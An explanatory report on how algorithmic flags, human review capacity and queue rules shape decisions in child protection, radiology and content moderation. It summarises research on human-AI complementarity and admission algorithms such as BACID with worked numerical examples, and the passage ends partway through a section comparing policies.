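# Algorithmic flags and human case assignment under time pressure

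## How does a case get from an algorithm's flag to a human decision?

Many organisations have to find a small number of harmful or urgent cases among far more than their staff can examine. Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging maltreatment, and social workers have only minutes to decide which families to visit (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2026). Facebook had 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers (Lykouris and Weng, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, 2024). In the United Kingdom, an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, 2026).

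A common approach is to run every case through a classifier, a program that uses past examples to estimate how likely a case is to be of the kind sought. If this estimate, called the score, passes a chosen threshold, the case gets a flag marking it for attention. A person then usually makes the decision, often in a hurry. The outcome depends on the classifier's accuracy, but also on how many cases the staff can review, who receives each case, how long it waits and whether the reviewer is free to disagree with the flag.

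### The path of one case

*QUEST* (2021), by Makhijani, Shah and colleagues at Facebook, describes the company's system for reviewing posts. When a user publishes a post, a classifier scores it, for example for hate speech. If the score passes the threshold, the post gets a flag. A complaint from another user can also send it for review.

The next step is admission, the decision to let the case into the queue for human review. Lykouris and Weng explain that platforms often use two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves posts that score below the lower one online, and sends only those in between to people. The reasoning is that a reviewer is most likely to change the outcome when the score is borderline. As a result, a person may never see the posts with the highest scores.

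The next step is case assignment, the choice of who handles which case. Each of Facebook's queues held posts of one kind, such as suspected hate speech from a particular region. When a reviewer became free, the system picked a post from the queues that matched her language and training, and it could reorder the waiting posts as some gathered views. She could judge the post harmless, pass it to a colleague or take it down. Her decision also becomes an example the company can use to train its classifier, and posts that never enter a queue provide no such examples.

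Child protection and radiology cases go through much the same stages. The table compares the Facebook post with a referral in the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran a trial, and with a head scan at an emergency department that installed bleeding-detection software in 2018. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* examines the software's use there.

| Stage | Child protection | Radiology | Content moderation |
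|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | A teacher, doctor or police officer calls a hotline | A scanner produces a CT image of the head | A user publishes a post |
| Score | Software rates each child from 1 to 20 | Software checks the image for bleeding | A classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a rule |
| Flag | None; the team sees the score itself | A notification appears at the radiologist's workstation | The score passes a threshold |
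| Admission | Nearly every referral goes to a team | Every scan stays on the reading list | Only some posts enter the queue |
| Assignment | The team that meets the next weekday morning | The radiologist working through the list | A reviewer with the right language and skills |
| Decision and consequence | An investigator visits, or the agency closes the referral | The radiologist reports, and doctors treat or do not | The post stays up or comes down |

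The division into six stages is only a convenience. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) count nine in radiology alone, because they begin with the doctor's order for a scan and end with follow-up of the patient. Some cases also skip stages. *Sibyl* (2021) studied child welfare screening in a Colorado county, where a supervisor can send an investigator at once if a child seems to be in immediate danger. The remaining referrals wait for the next day's team, which discusses each for one to two minutes.

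The largest difference is in the admission row. At the hospital and in the Colorado county, a person looks at practically every case, whatever its score, while on a large platform no reviewer sees most posts.

### Three roles for a classifier

A classifier can inform a decision that a person makes. In the Colorado trial, one team member, typically the supervisor, looked up the score after the team had heard the full account of the call. The score predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. The model's inputs did not include the allegation in the current call, so the team always had information that the score did not reflect. Teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the discussions where they could.

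Staff can be under pressure to follow an algorithm's advice even when they are allowed to reject it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, referrals with a foster care score of 18 or more were labeled "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a call worker could override the recommendation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

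Another role is to order the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, defines one type of radiology software in its *Product Classification* as helping clinicians see urgent scans sooner while providing no information from the image "other than triage and notification". The emergency department used to read its scans in order of arrival. With the software running, a suspected bleed could move ahead, but the radiologist still had to find the bleed herself. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notice cut it by 7.6%.

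The classifier can also decide which cases no person sees. Double thresholds like Facebook's do this for both the highest and lowest scores. Nash and colleagues examine a medical version, in which software would report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist looking at it. One product, from Oxipit, already has European certification for this use. British radiation rules currently forbid it because a human operator must sign the report. The proposal would also remove the usual way of noticing mistakes, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software classifies as normal.

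Ordering a queue can have the same effect as withholding cases from human reviewers. If reviewers finish the queue every day, the order affects only how long each case waits. But if they never reach the bottom, the lowest-ranked cases get no review, even though nobody chose to exclude them.

The same kind of program can also serve different roles. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) list three in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*: supporting the people who read mammograms, directing human effort towards high-risk women, or replacing one of the two readers that British screening requires. They tested the third on past cases from two London centres. Human readings fell by half among the eligible cases, but some of the saved work moved to a later stage, where the number of cases sent to a pair of readers for a final ruling rose by 53%.

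### Measuring the classifier and the reviewers

Consider an invented organisation that receives 1,000 cases a day, of which 50 are harmful. Its classifier sorts them as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that a classifier or reviewer catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten flags are false alarms because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 10% of them produces 95 false alarms, compared with 40 correct flags.

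Real streams can be far more imbalanced. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, the invented classifier's precision would drop to about 2%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alarms. Nash and colleagues cite studies of chest X-ray software with sensitivity above 99% but specificity of only 28% to 67%. Between a third and nearly three quarters of normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist.

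Sensitivity also depends on which cases a study counts. In the breast screening study, the combination of one reader, the software and the final ruling had a specificity of 96.8%, a precision of 20.0% and a sensitivity of 49.2%. The sensitivity was low because Warren and colleagues counted every cancer found over 39 months, including those found only at the next screening round. The combination caught 92.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found.

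Review capacity is the number of cases that reviewers can handle in a day, and utilisation is the share of their available time that arriving work takes up. The invented organisation can review 120 cases a day, so 135 daily flags put utilisation at 112.5% and add 15 cases to the backlog every day unless somebody discards them. Delays can grow sharply even when utilisation is below 100%. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, a rise from 96.4% to 99.6% lengthened the average time to a decision from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

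Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they act on a mistaken flag despite contradictory information. They also describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err start to ignore it even when it is right.

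### Better judgement and better-directed attention

Suppose the invented organisation's reviewers catch 90% of the harmful cases they see. Without flags, they can only pick their 120 cases at random. On average, 6 of those cases are harmful, and the reviewers catch 5.4 of the day's 50.

If the reviewers instead draw their 120 cases from the 135 flagged ones, they see about 36 harmful cases and catch 32. The gain is nearly sixfold because 30% of flagged cases are harmful (the flags' precision), compared with 5% of all cases in the stream. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch 90% of the harmful cases they see in either group, but under time pressure they may not.

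In this example no individual judgement has improved. A flag can help a reviewer decide a case more accurately, or it can direct her limited time to the cases where it does the most good. When review capacity is short, the second effect can be much larger than the first. Perfect reviewers who picked cases at random would catch 6 harmful cases a day, 26 fewer than fallible reviewers with flags.

A classifier's score can help moderators choose which tweets to read even when it is too unreliable to decide whether any one tweet is hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier they tested could be trusted to remove hateful tweets unaided. Each either missed much of the hate or flagged a lot of other speech, and GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, had the same problem. Yet about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. A moderator who read only those tweets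 would find hateful ones roughly 16 times as often as one who read at random, although about 95% of what she read would still not be hateful.

In child protection, the two effects are linked. The Colorado teams discussed every referral whether or not they could see a score, so the score could not affect which files they looked at. It could change how they judged a referral, which determined where investigators went, so better judgement by the teams directed investigators' attention better. Investigators visited about 30% of referred families, and Grimon and Mills found no change in that overall rate, only in which families were visited.

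Neither kind of help guarantees complementarity, the result that people and algorithm together do better than the better of the two alone. In symbols, with Q for the quality of the outcome on some agreed measure,

Q(person and algorithm) > max{Q(person alone), Q(algorithm alone)}.

A person working with an algorithm should do better than either would alone. If a doctor alone is right in 80% of cases, an algorithm alone in 85% and the two together in 83%, the algorithm has helped the doctor, but using the algorithm alone would have been more accurate.

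The choice of Q can determine whether a system meets the condition. If the invented organisation acted on every flag without review, it would stop 40 harmful cases a day, compared with 32 when reviewers check the flags and about 5 when reviewers work alone. The combination of algorithm and reviewers therefore fails the condition if Q is the number of harmful cases stopped. But acting on every flag would also mean acting against 95 harmless cases a day, for example by removing lawful posts or investigating blameless families. Suppose the reviewers clear every harmless case they see, and the organisation takes no action on the 15 flags they have no time for. Compared with acting on every flag, the combination then misses 8 more harmful cases but avoids 95 wrongful actions. It is better overall if a wrongful action is more than about a twelfth as bad as missing a harmful case.

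In real comparisons, one side of the inequality may also be unobservable. Grimon and Mills conclude that social workers who had the algorithm's score did better than either social workers or the algorithm alone. But they had to estimate the algorithm's performance, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a trial group in which it decided by itself.

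## When do a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone?

On average, people are more accurate with an algorithm's advice than without it, but they still do worse than the person or the algorithm alone, whichever is better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

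Results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combinations fell short by 0.27 standard deviations. In creation tasks, such as writing text, they came out ahead by 0.19, although with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. Judging whether a post breaks a rule or whether a family needs a visit is a decision task. Decision tasks made up about 85% of Vaccaro and colleagues' results.

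The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. At classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

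Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern may also reflect how people compared with the AI before they saw its advice. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The advice added 14 percentage points on hotel reviews and only 9 on birds, but the people judging hotel reviews began 18 points behind the AI and so still finished 4 points behind it, while those classifying birds began 8 points ahead.

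When an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can improve just by copying it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that this leaves little reason to involve a person, apart from legal and ethical ones. One example is face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on this task and reports that people with AI help never surpassed the AI's own accuracy.

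The design of the experiments may be partly to blame. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. Results in those conditions were better by 0.34 standard deviations, though the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.69. Where the AI also explained its answers, the difference was 0.60. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative results.

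None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain this. Real reviewers may also wait a long time for feedback. In the Colorado child protection trial, a team could wait two years to learn whether a score was right.

Results vary widely around these averages. The averages also come mostly from people judging cases they were given, so they don't measure how much flags help people choose which cases to examine. They may not hold in the field, where Grimon and Mills found signs of complementarity.

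### Two conditions for a gain

In the earlier example, the doctor is right in 80% of cases and the algorithm in 85%. If each case has two possible answers and the doctor also gets wrong every case that the algorithm gets wrong, she cannot correct any of its mistakes, and the two together can at best match the algorithm. So the first condition for a gain is that the doctor is right in some cases where the algorithm is wrong.

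Suppose instead that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 cases, both are then right in 68 and both wrong in 3, and they disagree in the other 29. At least one has the right answer in 97 cases, but someone has to work out which. If they keep the answers on which they agree,

combined accuracy = P(both right) + P(disagree) × s,

where s is the share of disagreements that they resolve correctly. The algorithm is right in 17 of the 29 disagreements, so siding with it every time gives 68 + 17 = 85 correct decisions, the same as using the algorithm alone. To do better, the doctor must resolve at least 18 correctly. This is the second condition: someone must be able to tell whom to trust on which case.

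In the earlier example, the doctor and algorithm together were right in 83% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, they resolved 15 of the 29 disagreements correctly, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. The doctor had enough knowledge to correct the algorithm, but she also rejected its advice when it was right.

One reason a person and an algorithm make different mistakes is that the person has private information, meaning facts the algorithm lacks, such as the allegations that the Colorado teams heard. But this information helps only if people rely on it in the right cases. A doctor who always defers to the algorithm loses her 12 correct disagreements. If she never defers, she is back at 80%. Deferring some of the time helps only if she defers more often when the algorithm is right than when it is wrong.

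An organisation can also decide in advance when to rely on the algorithm, by giving some cases to it and others to people. Only 3 of the experiments in the meta-analysis split the work this way. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

### Splitting cases by the algorithm's confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; working paper, revised August 2026) offers a method for deciding which cases to give to whom. The method requires a calibrated algorithm, meaning that when the algorithm puts the probability of a "yes" at 70%, the answer is yes in 70% of such cases. The paper defines V(x) as the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing x, the algorithm's probability of a "yes".

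If the algorithm decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. The case therefore goes to a person if V(x) is at least this high, and to the algorithm otherwise.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the algorithm gives a probability of either x = 0.95 or x = 0.60 and is right that often. At x = 0.95, people who see the probability are right 93% of the time, so V(0.95) = 0.93 and the algorithm should decide. At x = 0.60, they are right 75% of the time, so V(0.60) = 0.75 and the person should decide. With 100 cases of each kind, the algorithm alone gets 155 right, people who see its probabilities get 168, and splitting the cases this way gets 170.

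A perfectly rational person who can see the algorithm's probability would never do worse than the algorithm, because she could always copy its answer. When V(x) is below max{x, 1 − x}, as it is at 0.95 in this example, people depart from the algorithm's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues call V(x) a sufficient statistic because anyone who knows V(x), and how often each value of x occurs, can predict the accuracy of many different arrangements without knowing why people make mistakes. These predictions rest on the assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the algorithm conveys, not on the wording or the mix of cases behind it.

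The same curve shows how much to tell people. Suppose the algorithm reports 0.5 for an even mix of cases whose actual probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. People will be right V(0.5) of the time. If the algorithm reported the exact probabilities, they would be right the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) of the time. If V is convex (curved upwards like a U), that average is at least as high as V(0.5), so it is best to show the exact figure. If precise information makes people much lazier, V can curve the other way, and withholding some of the information can then improve accuracy.

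To measure V(x), Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 Americans in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia. Participants saw each statement with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had no internet access, and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win a $20 prize. V(x) is their accuracy at each value of x, smoothed into a curve.

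When GPT-4o was completely uncertain, giving a probability of 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they were right less often than if they had copied its answer. The best design therefore let GPT-4o decide those cases and gave people the rest. It also showed people the exact probability, because their accuracy followed a roughly U-shaped curve as that probability rose.

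In September 2024 a second group tested this design and four others. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Predicted from the first group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and do not see the algorithm's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see its exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
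| Algorithm decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Algorithm decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The algorithm alone would have scored 73.3%. The last arrangement scored 1.6 percentage points higher than that and 6 points higher than people alone, so it achieves complementarity. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing up the cases. Showing people the probability on their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

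The largest error was in the first row, where people did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also somewhat easier for people. This mildly violates the assumption behind the method and means that the strengths of people and the algorithm overlapped a little.

Participants relied too little on the algorithm mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the algorithm would have raised it by 0.1. In an earlier study they cite, however, professional radiologists judged their own abilities well but gave the algorithm too little weight. Training that helps one group may therefore do little for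 the other.

A better algorithm leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. The model alone got 86.4% of statements right. The best design would still send people 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision with the model's probability in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These forecasts assume that people respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. The model's true accuracy may be higher, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors that Agarwal and colleagues checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

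An organisation using this method would need to choose its objective carefully. If 50 of 1,000 cases are harmful, an algorithm that calls every case harmless is right 95% of the time but stops no harm. V(x) can measure other objectives, such as one that gives extra weight to missed harmful cases, as long as the organisation can observe the results. The organisation should also measure V(x) at the speed its reviewers normally work, because hurry may lower it. The basic rule doesn't account for the reviewers' limited time. It would send them 45.5% of 1,000 cases, or 455 a day, but the invented organisation can review only 120.

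### Recommendations designed around people's responses

When a person has to make every decision, whether for legal reasons or because she knows something important that isn't in the algorithm's data, the organisation can change only the algorithm's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that the most accurate algorithm often doesn't give the best advice.

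In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the algorithm can recommend "yes", recommend "no" or make no recommendation. They assume that a person either follows a recommendation or ignores it, and that nobody responds by doing the opposite. A recommendation can change the outcome only when the person follows it and would otherwise have decided differently. The algorithm's value is the total benefit from those changed decisions, minus any harm. An algorithm designed to maximize accuracy over all cases gives weight to many cases where its advice makes no difference.

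One experiment tested this with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. The person knew which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Whether an applicant was good depended on both. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either piece of information alone would have been right 76% of the time.

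The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring everyone except type A. People with its advice made the right decision 76.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% for people with no advice, but they did no better than the algorithm alone.

Another algorithm left out the engineers, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. Most of the remaining type E applicants were bad, so it recommended rejecting type E as well. A company that always followed its recommendations would turn away good engineers. But people often overrode it for engineers, and they made the right decision 81.6% of the time. They did better than people using the most accurate algorithm, even though they departed from the advice more often (25.6% of cases, compared with 19.7%).

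McLaughlin and Spiess also tried algorithms that made no recommendation for some personality types. One of these was the best in theory, and a perfectly rational person using it would have made one mistake in 25. Real people scored 80.1% with it, which was not statistically different from the 81.6% they scored with the simpler algorithm. People seem to lose some of the benefit when the advice is more complicated.

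The two conditions may explain why advice helped much more here than in the fact-checking experiment. In the hiring task, the person and the algorithm each had information the other lacked, and the person knew for certain when hers was decisive, because every engineer was good. The algorithm had no data on which applicants were engineers, so it could not have passed those cases to a person in advance. In fact-checking, the algorithm's probability already showed where people could help, and people were poor judges of their own knowledge.

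The hiring task was also unusually favourable. Participants were shown how role and personality type determined ability and were given an explanation of the algorithm. About 35% of those who started failed the comprehension questions and could not continue. The designers knew exactly what private information participants had, whereas a child protection agency does not know what each social worker will notice or when she will follow advice. For such settings, McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on the mistakes people make without it. They assume that people are more willing to take advice where they decide badly alone. This approach requires records that show which past decisions were mistakes.

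### How a workflow changes later skills

A division of labour also affects what people and algorithms learn, so an arrangement that works best today may be a poor choice later. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites a field experiment in which students did better while they could use an ordinary GPT-4 interface. When they lost access, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version with guidance informed by teachers largely prevented this harm.

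Heydari uses a mathematical model to explore the consequences for scarce human review. Its results depend on values he chose, not on measurements from any organisation. Four cases arrive in each of 30 periods, and every case goes through three stages. An AI handles every stage, and a case succeeds only if all three stages are done correctly. One specialist is available for each stage, but the organisation has time for only one review per period.

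At first, each of the three AIs is right 60% of the time, so 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases succeed. A specialist corrects 40% of the AI errors she reviews. One review adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.058 successful cases on average, but takes specialist time worth 0.083 successful cases. An organisation that judged reviews by their immediate return would never do any.

However, each review also has a 25% chance of improving the specialist's skill, and a successful correction has an 80% chance of improving the AI. Without reviews, neither improves, and the organisation completes about 17 cases over the 30 periods, counting later cases slightly less than earlier ones. It completes about 29 under the best policy, even after subtracting the cost of reviews. Once every AI reaches 90% accuracy, the highest level in the model, reviews are no longer worth their cost and the organisation should stop them.

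The best use of the next review also depends on what earlier reviews achieved. Suppose one specialist has become highly skilled while the other two stages have not improved. She should do the next review if her AI is still only 60% accurate, but the review should go to another stage if her AI has reached 75%. The best schedule fixed in advance completes only 26.6 cases because it cannot respond to such differences. A simple rule that picks the stage with the least accurate AI, and the more skilled specialist in a tie, captures almost all of the advantage of adapting.

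This model leaves out forgetting, so it cannot show how skills fade when people stop practising. In a separate illustration, Heydari compares two learning histories that leave people with the same 68% accuracy when they work alone, so a test of overall accuracy would not distinguish them. However, the histories differ in which of the AI's mistakes people learn to catch, and this is enough to change which workflow is best next.

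Fading skills can also make a declining system look better. In another of Heydari's examples, people's accuracy with AI falls from 90% to 85%, while their accuracy without it falls from 80% to 70%. The AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, although the organisation is now making more mistakes.

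## Which cases should a person see when there are too few reviewers?

Agarwal and colleagues' rule could send the invented organisation's reviewers far more cases than they have time for, leaving many cases where a person would help without review. Platforms often limit the load by sending people only the cases that score between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds closer together cuts the reviewers' workload but leaves more of the software's mistakes uncorrected.

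### How Facebook ranked its review queues in 2021

Makhijani and colleagues described the system in 2021, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, may have changed it since. At that time, one of the main measures for ranking posts in a queue was review value, the harm a review could prevent relative to the effort it took. This value could depend on how many views the post would probably attract, how severe the suspected violation was and how long the review would take. A quick check of a fast-spreading post could therefore come before a slow check of a worse post that few people would see.

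Facebook could also favour certain subjects. One formula that Makhijani and colleagues tested was

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃),

where the three values of p are the probabilities that a post concerns civic matters, health or COVID-19, and each w is a weight that Facebook chose. With a weight of 4, a post with 1,000 predicted views and a 50% chance of being about health ranks level with an ordinary post with 2,000 predicted views. In simulations, a weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible increase in coverage of these subjects, with only a modest fall in coverage of widely viewed posts overall.

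Reviewers also checked some of the software's decisions. A program periodically searched for borderline content and queued it for review if its type, view count and classifier score met certain conditions. The score had to be below a set threshold, so reviewers checked content the classifier was less certain about.

Facebook chose such thresholds using QUEST, a simulator that replayed past posts along with reviewers' actual schedules and skills. Staff could change a threshold, rerun the same period and see how many more posts entered the queues and how many more mistakes the reviewers would find. Standard queueing formulas were of little use because they assume steady arrivals and enough staff, and Facebook had neither. One weakness of a replay is that it has no human verdicts for posts that nobody reviewed.

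The simulations also showed that the best ranking can depend on the number of reviewers. One test covered 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable reviews in A and C. A strict order of A, then B, then C worked better when reviewers were scarce, because they spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, reserving 60% of assignments for A and C together and 40% for B worked better. Under the strict order, the extra reviewers would have worked through B before reaching the more valuable posts in C.

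In 2022 a Meta team that included four of the QUEST researchers described a method that did not need a fixed cut-off for admitting posts. According to Lykouris and Weng, the software kept all available posts in a pool and, whenever a reviewer became free, picked the post where a review would prevent harm fastest.

### Why fixed thresholds waste reviews

The invented organisation's classifier flags 135 cases on an average day. Suppose it flags 90 on Monday and 180 on Tuesday. Reviewers can handle 120 a day, so with a fixed threshold they have time for 30 more cases on Monday and can't get to 60 of Tuesday's. If the threshold had been lower on Monday, they would have spent the spare time on cases that otherwise got no review. Staffing varies too, so a threshold that suits a full team will flag too many cases for a small one.

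The other problem is that a middling score does not always mean a review would be valuable. If all mistakes were equally serious, a calibrated probability near 50% would mark the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. But some mistakes are worse than others, and many platforms score posts by expected harm.

In an invented example, half of all insults do 1 unit of harm for each hour online, and the other half are banter that does 1 unit of good. The average is zero, exactly on the borderline between net harm and net benefit. Of posts giving health advice, 20% are dangerous and do 10 units of harm an hour, while 80% are useful and do 5 units of good. The average is a net benefit of 2 units an hour, so a rule based on averages would leave these posts online without review.

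If the platform leaves all insults online, the harmful half causes an average of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units of harm per post per hour. If it leaves all health advice online, the dangerous fifth causes an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A reviewer who could identify the dangerous posts would therefore prevent four times as much harm per hour by checking health advice instead of insults, even though the insults are closer to the threshold.

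### A price for review time

An organisation can account for both problems by putting a price on its reviewers' time. A case should go to a person only if

expected gain from review ≥ price per minute × minutes needed,

where the price is what a reviewer could achieve with one more minute on other cases. In the terms of the previous section, the gain in accuracy is V(x) − max{x, 1 − x}, which was 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 correct decisions per case for the less certain cases in that section's example.

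Suppose the invented organisation's reviewers have 600 minutes a day and its 135 flagged cases fall into three kinds.

| Kind of case | Cases a day | Gain per review | Minutes per review | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 45 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Standard | 60 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 30 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |

Reviewing every case would take 780 minutes, but only 600 are available. The best plan is to review all the quick and standard cases, which takes 480 minutes, and spend the remaining 120 on 12 slow ones. Each slow review gains the most, but slow cases come last because they take ten minutes each, and spending that time on quick cases would gain more, 15 points in total.

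If the reviewers had one more minute, they would spend it on slow cases and gain 0.8 points, so a new case is worth reviewing only if it gains at least 0.8 points per minute. A new case that takes five minutes and gains 3 points falls short, at 0.6 points per minute. The reviewers should leave it to the software, even though they would decide it better.

If half the reviewers are ill, the remaining 300 minutes cover the quick cases and 24 standard ones, leaving no time for slow cases. The value of additional reviewer time rises to 1.0. On a day with only 60 flagged cases, that value can fall to zero, and any case where a person would help is worth sending. The organisation would have to recalculate the value whenever arrivals or staffing changed, but it may not know about those changes in advance.

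### Using the queue to set the price

Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm, Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay (BACID), that uses the length of the queue as a running estimate of the value of reviewers' time. Their model divides time into short periods, such as hours, with at most one post arriving in each. The algorithm is given each post's type and how harm varies within that type, but only a reviewer can discover whether a particular post is harmful.

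When a post arrives, BACID leaves it online if posts of that kind do more good than harm on average, and removes it otherwise. This decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it.

Next, BACID calculates the loss if no reviewer ever sees the post. For posts of kind k, let r be the smaller of the average hourly harm from leaving such posts online and the average hourly benefit lost by removing them. If people would view the post for ℓ hours, the expected loss without review is r × ℓ. Lykouris and Weng call this the idiosyncrasy loss because it comes from differences between individual posts of the same kind. More data about that kind would not remove it.

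Admitting the post also has a cost, because other posts then wait longer and the software's mistakes on them last longer. BACID estimates this cost from Q, the number of posts of the same kind already waiting. The estimate makes sense because total waiting time equals the queue length added up over all the hours: ten posts waiting for one hour add ten post-hours of delay. BACID admits the new post if

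β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

The constant β determines how long a queue the platform will accept. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of kinds of post and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. Dividing both sides of β × r × ℓ ≥ Q by β gives r × ℓ ≥ Q/β, so Q/β is the smallest value of r × ℓ for which a post is sent for review.

Suppose insults and health advice both attract views for 200 hours. With two kinds of post, β = 1/√(2 × 200) = 0.05, and each waiting post adds 20 to the threshold for reviewing another of its kind. Six insults and ten health posts are waiting. One more of each then arrives in successive hours, and no reviews finish in between.

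- The new insult would lose 0.5 × 200 = 100 without a review. The price is 6 × 20 = 120, so BACID does not admit it.
- The new health post would lose 2 × 200 = 400. The price is 10 × 20 = 200, so BACID admits it.

If reviewers caught up until only three insults were waiting, the cut-off would fall to 60 and BACID would admit the same insult. BACID therefore adjusts the cut-off to the workload without forecasting arrivals or staffing.

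BACID's scheduling rule multiplies the number of posts in each queue by μ, the rate at which a reviewer finishes posts of that kind, and assigns the reviewer the oldest post from the queue with the highest result. If an insult takes two hours to review on average and a health post takes five, the rates are 0.5 and 0.2 posts per hour. With six insults and ten health posts waiting, the results are 3 and 2, so the reviewer gets an insult next.

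The scheduling rule puts insults first, although they are less harmful than health posts. The admission rule has already weighed the harm, so the scheduling rule compares the price of an hour of review time in each queue. Reviewing an insult has a price of 120 and takes two hours, or 60 an hour. Reviewing a health post has a price of 200 and takes five hours, or 40 an hour. Working on the queue with the higher hourly price brings the two hourly prices closer together.

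### Comparing the queue rule with simpler policies

Lykouris and Weng compare policies by their regret, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark is limited by the reviewers' capacity, but it is calculated with arrivals and staffing known in advance. Its simplest version also assumes that every post admitted for review is reviewed immediately.

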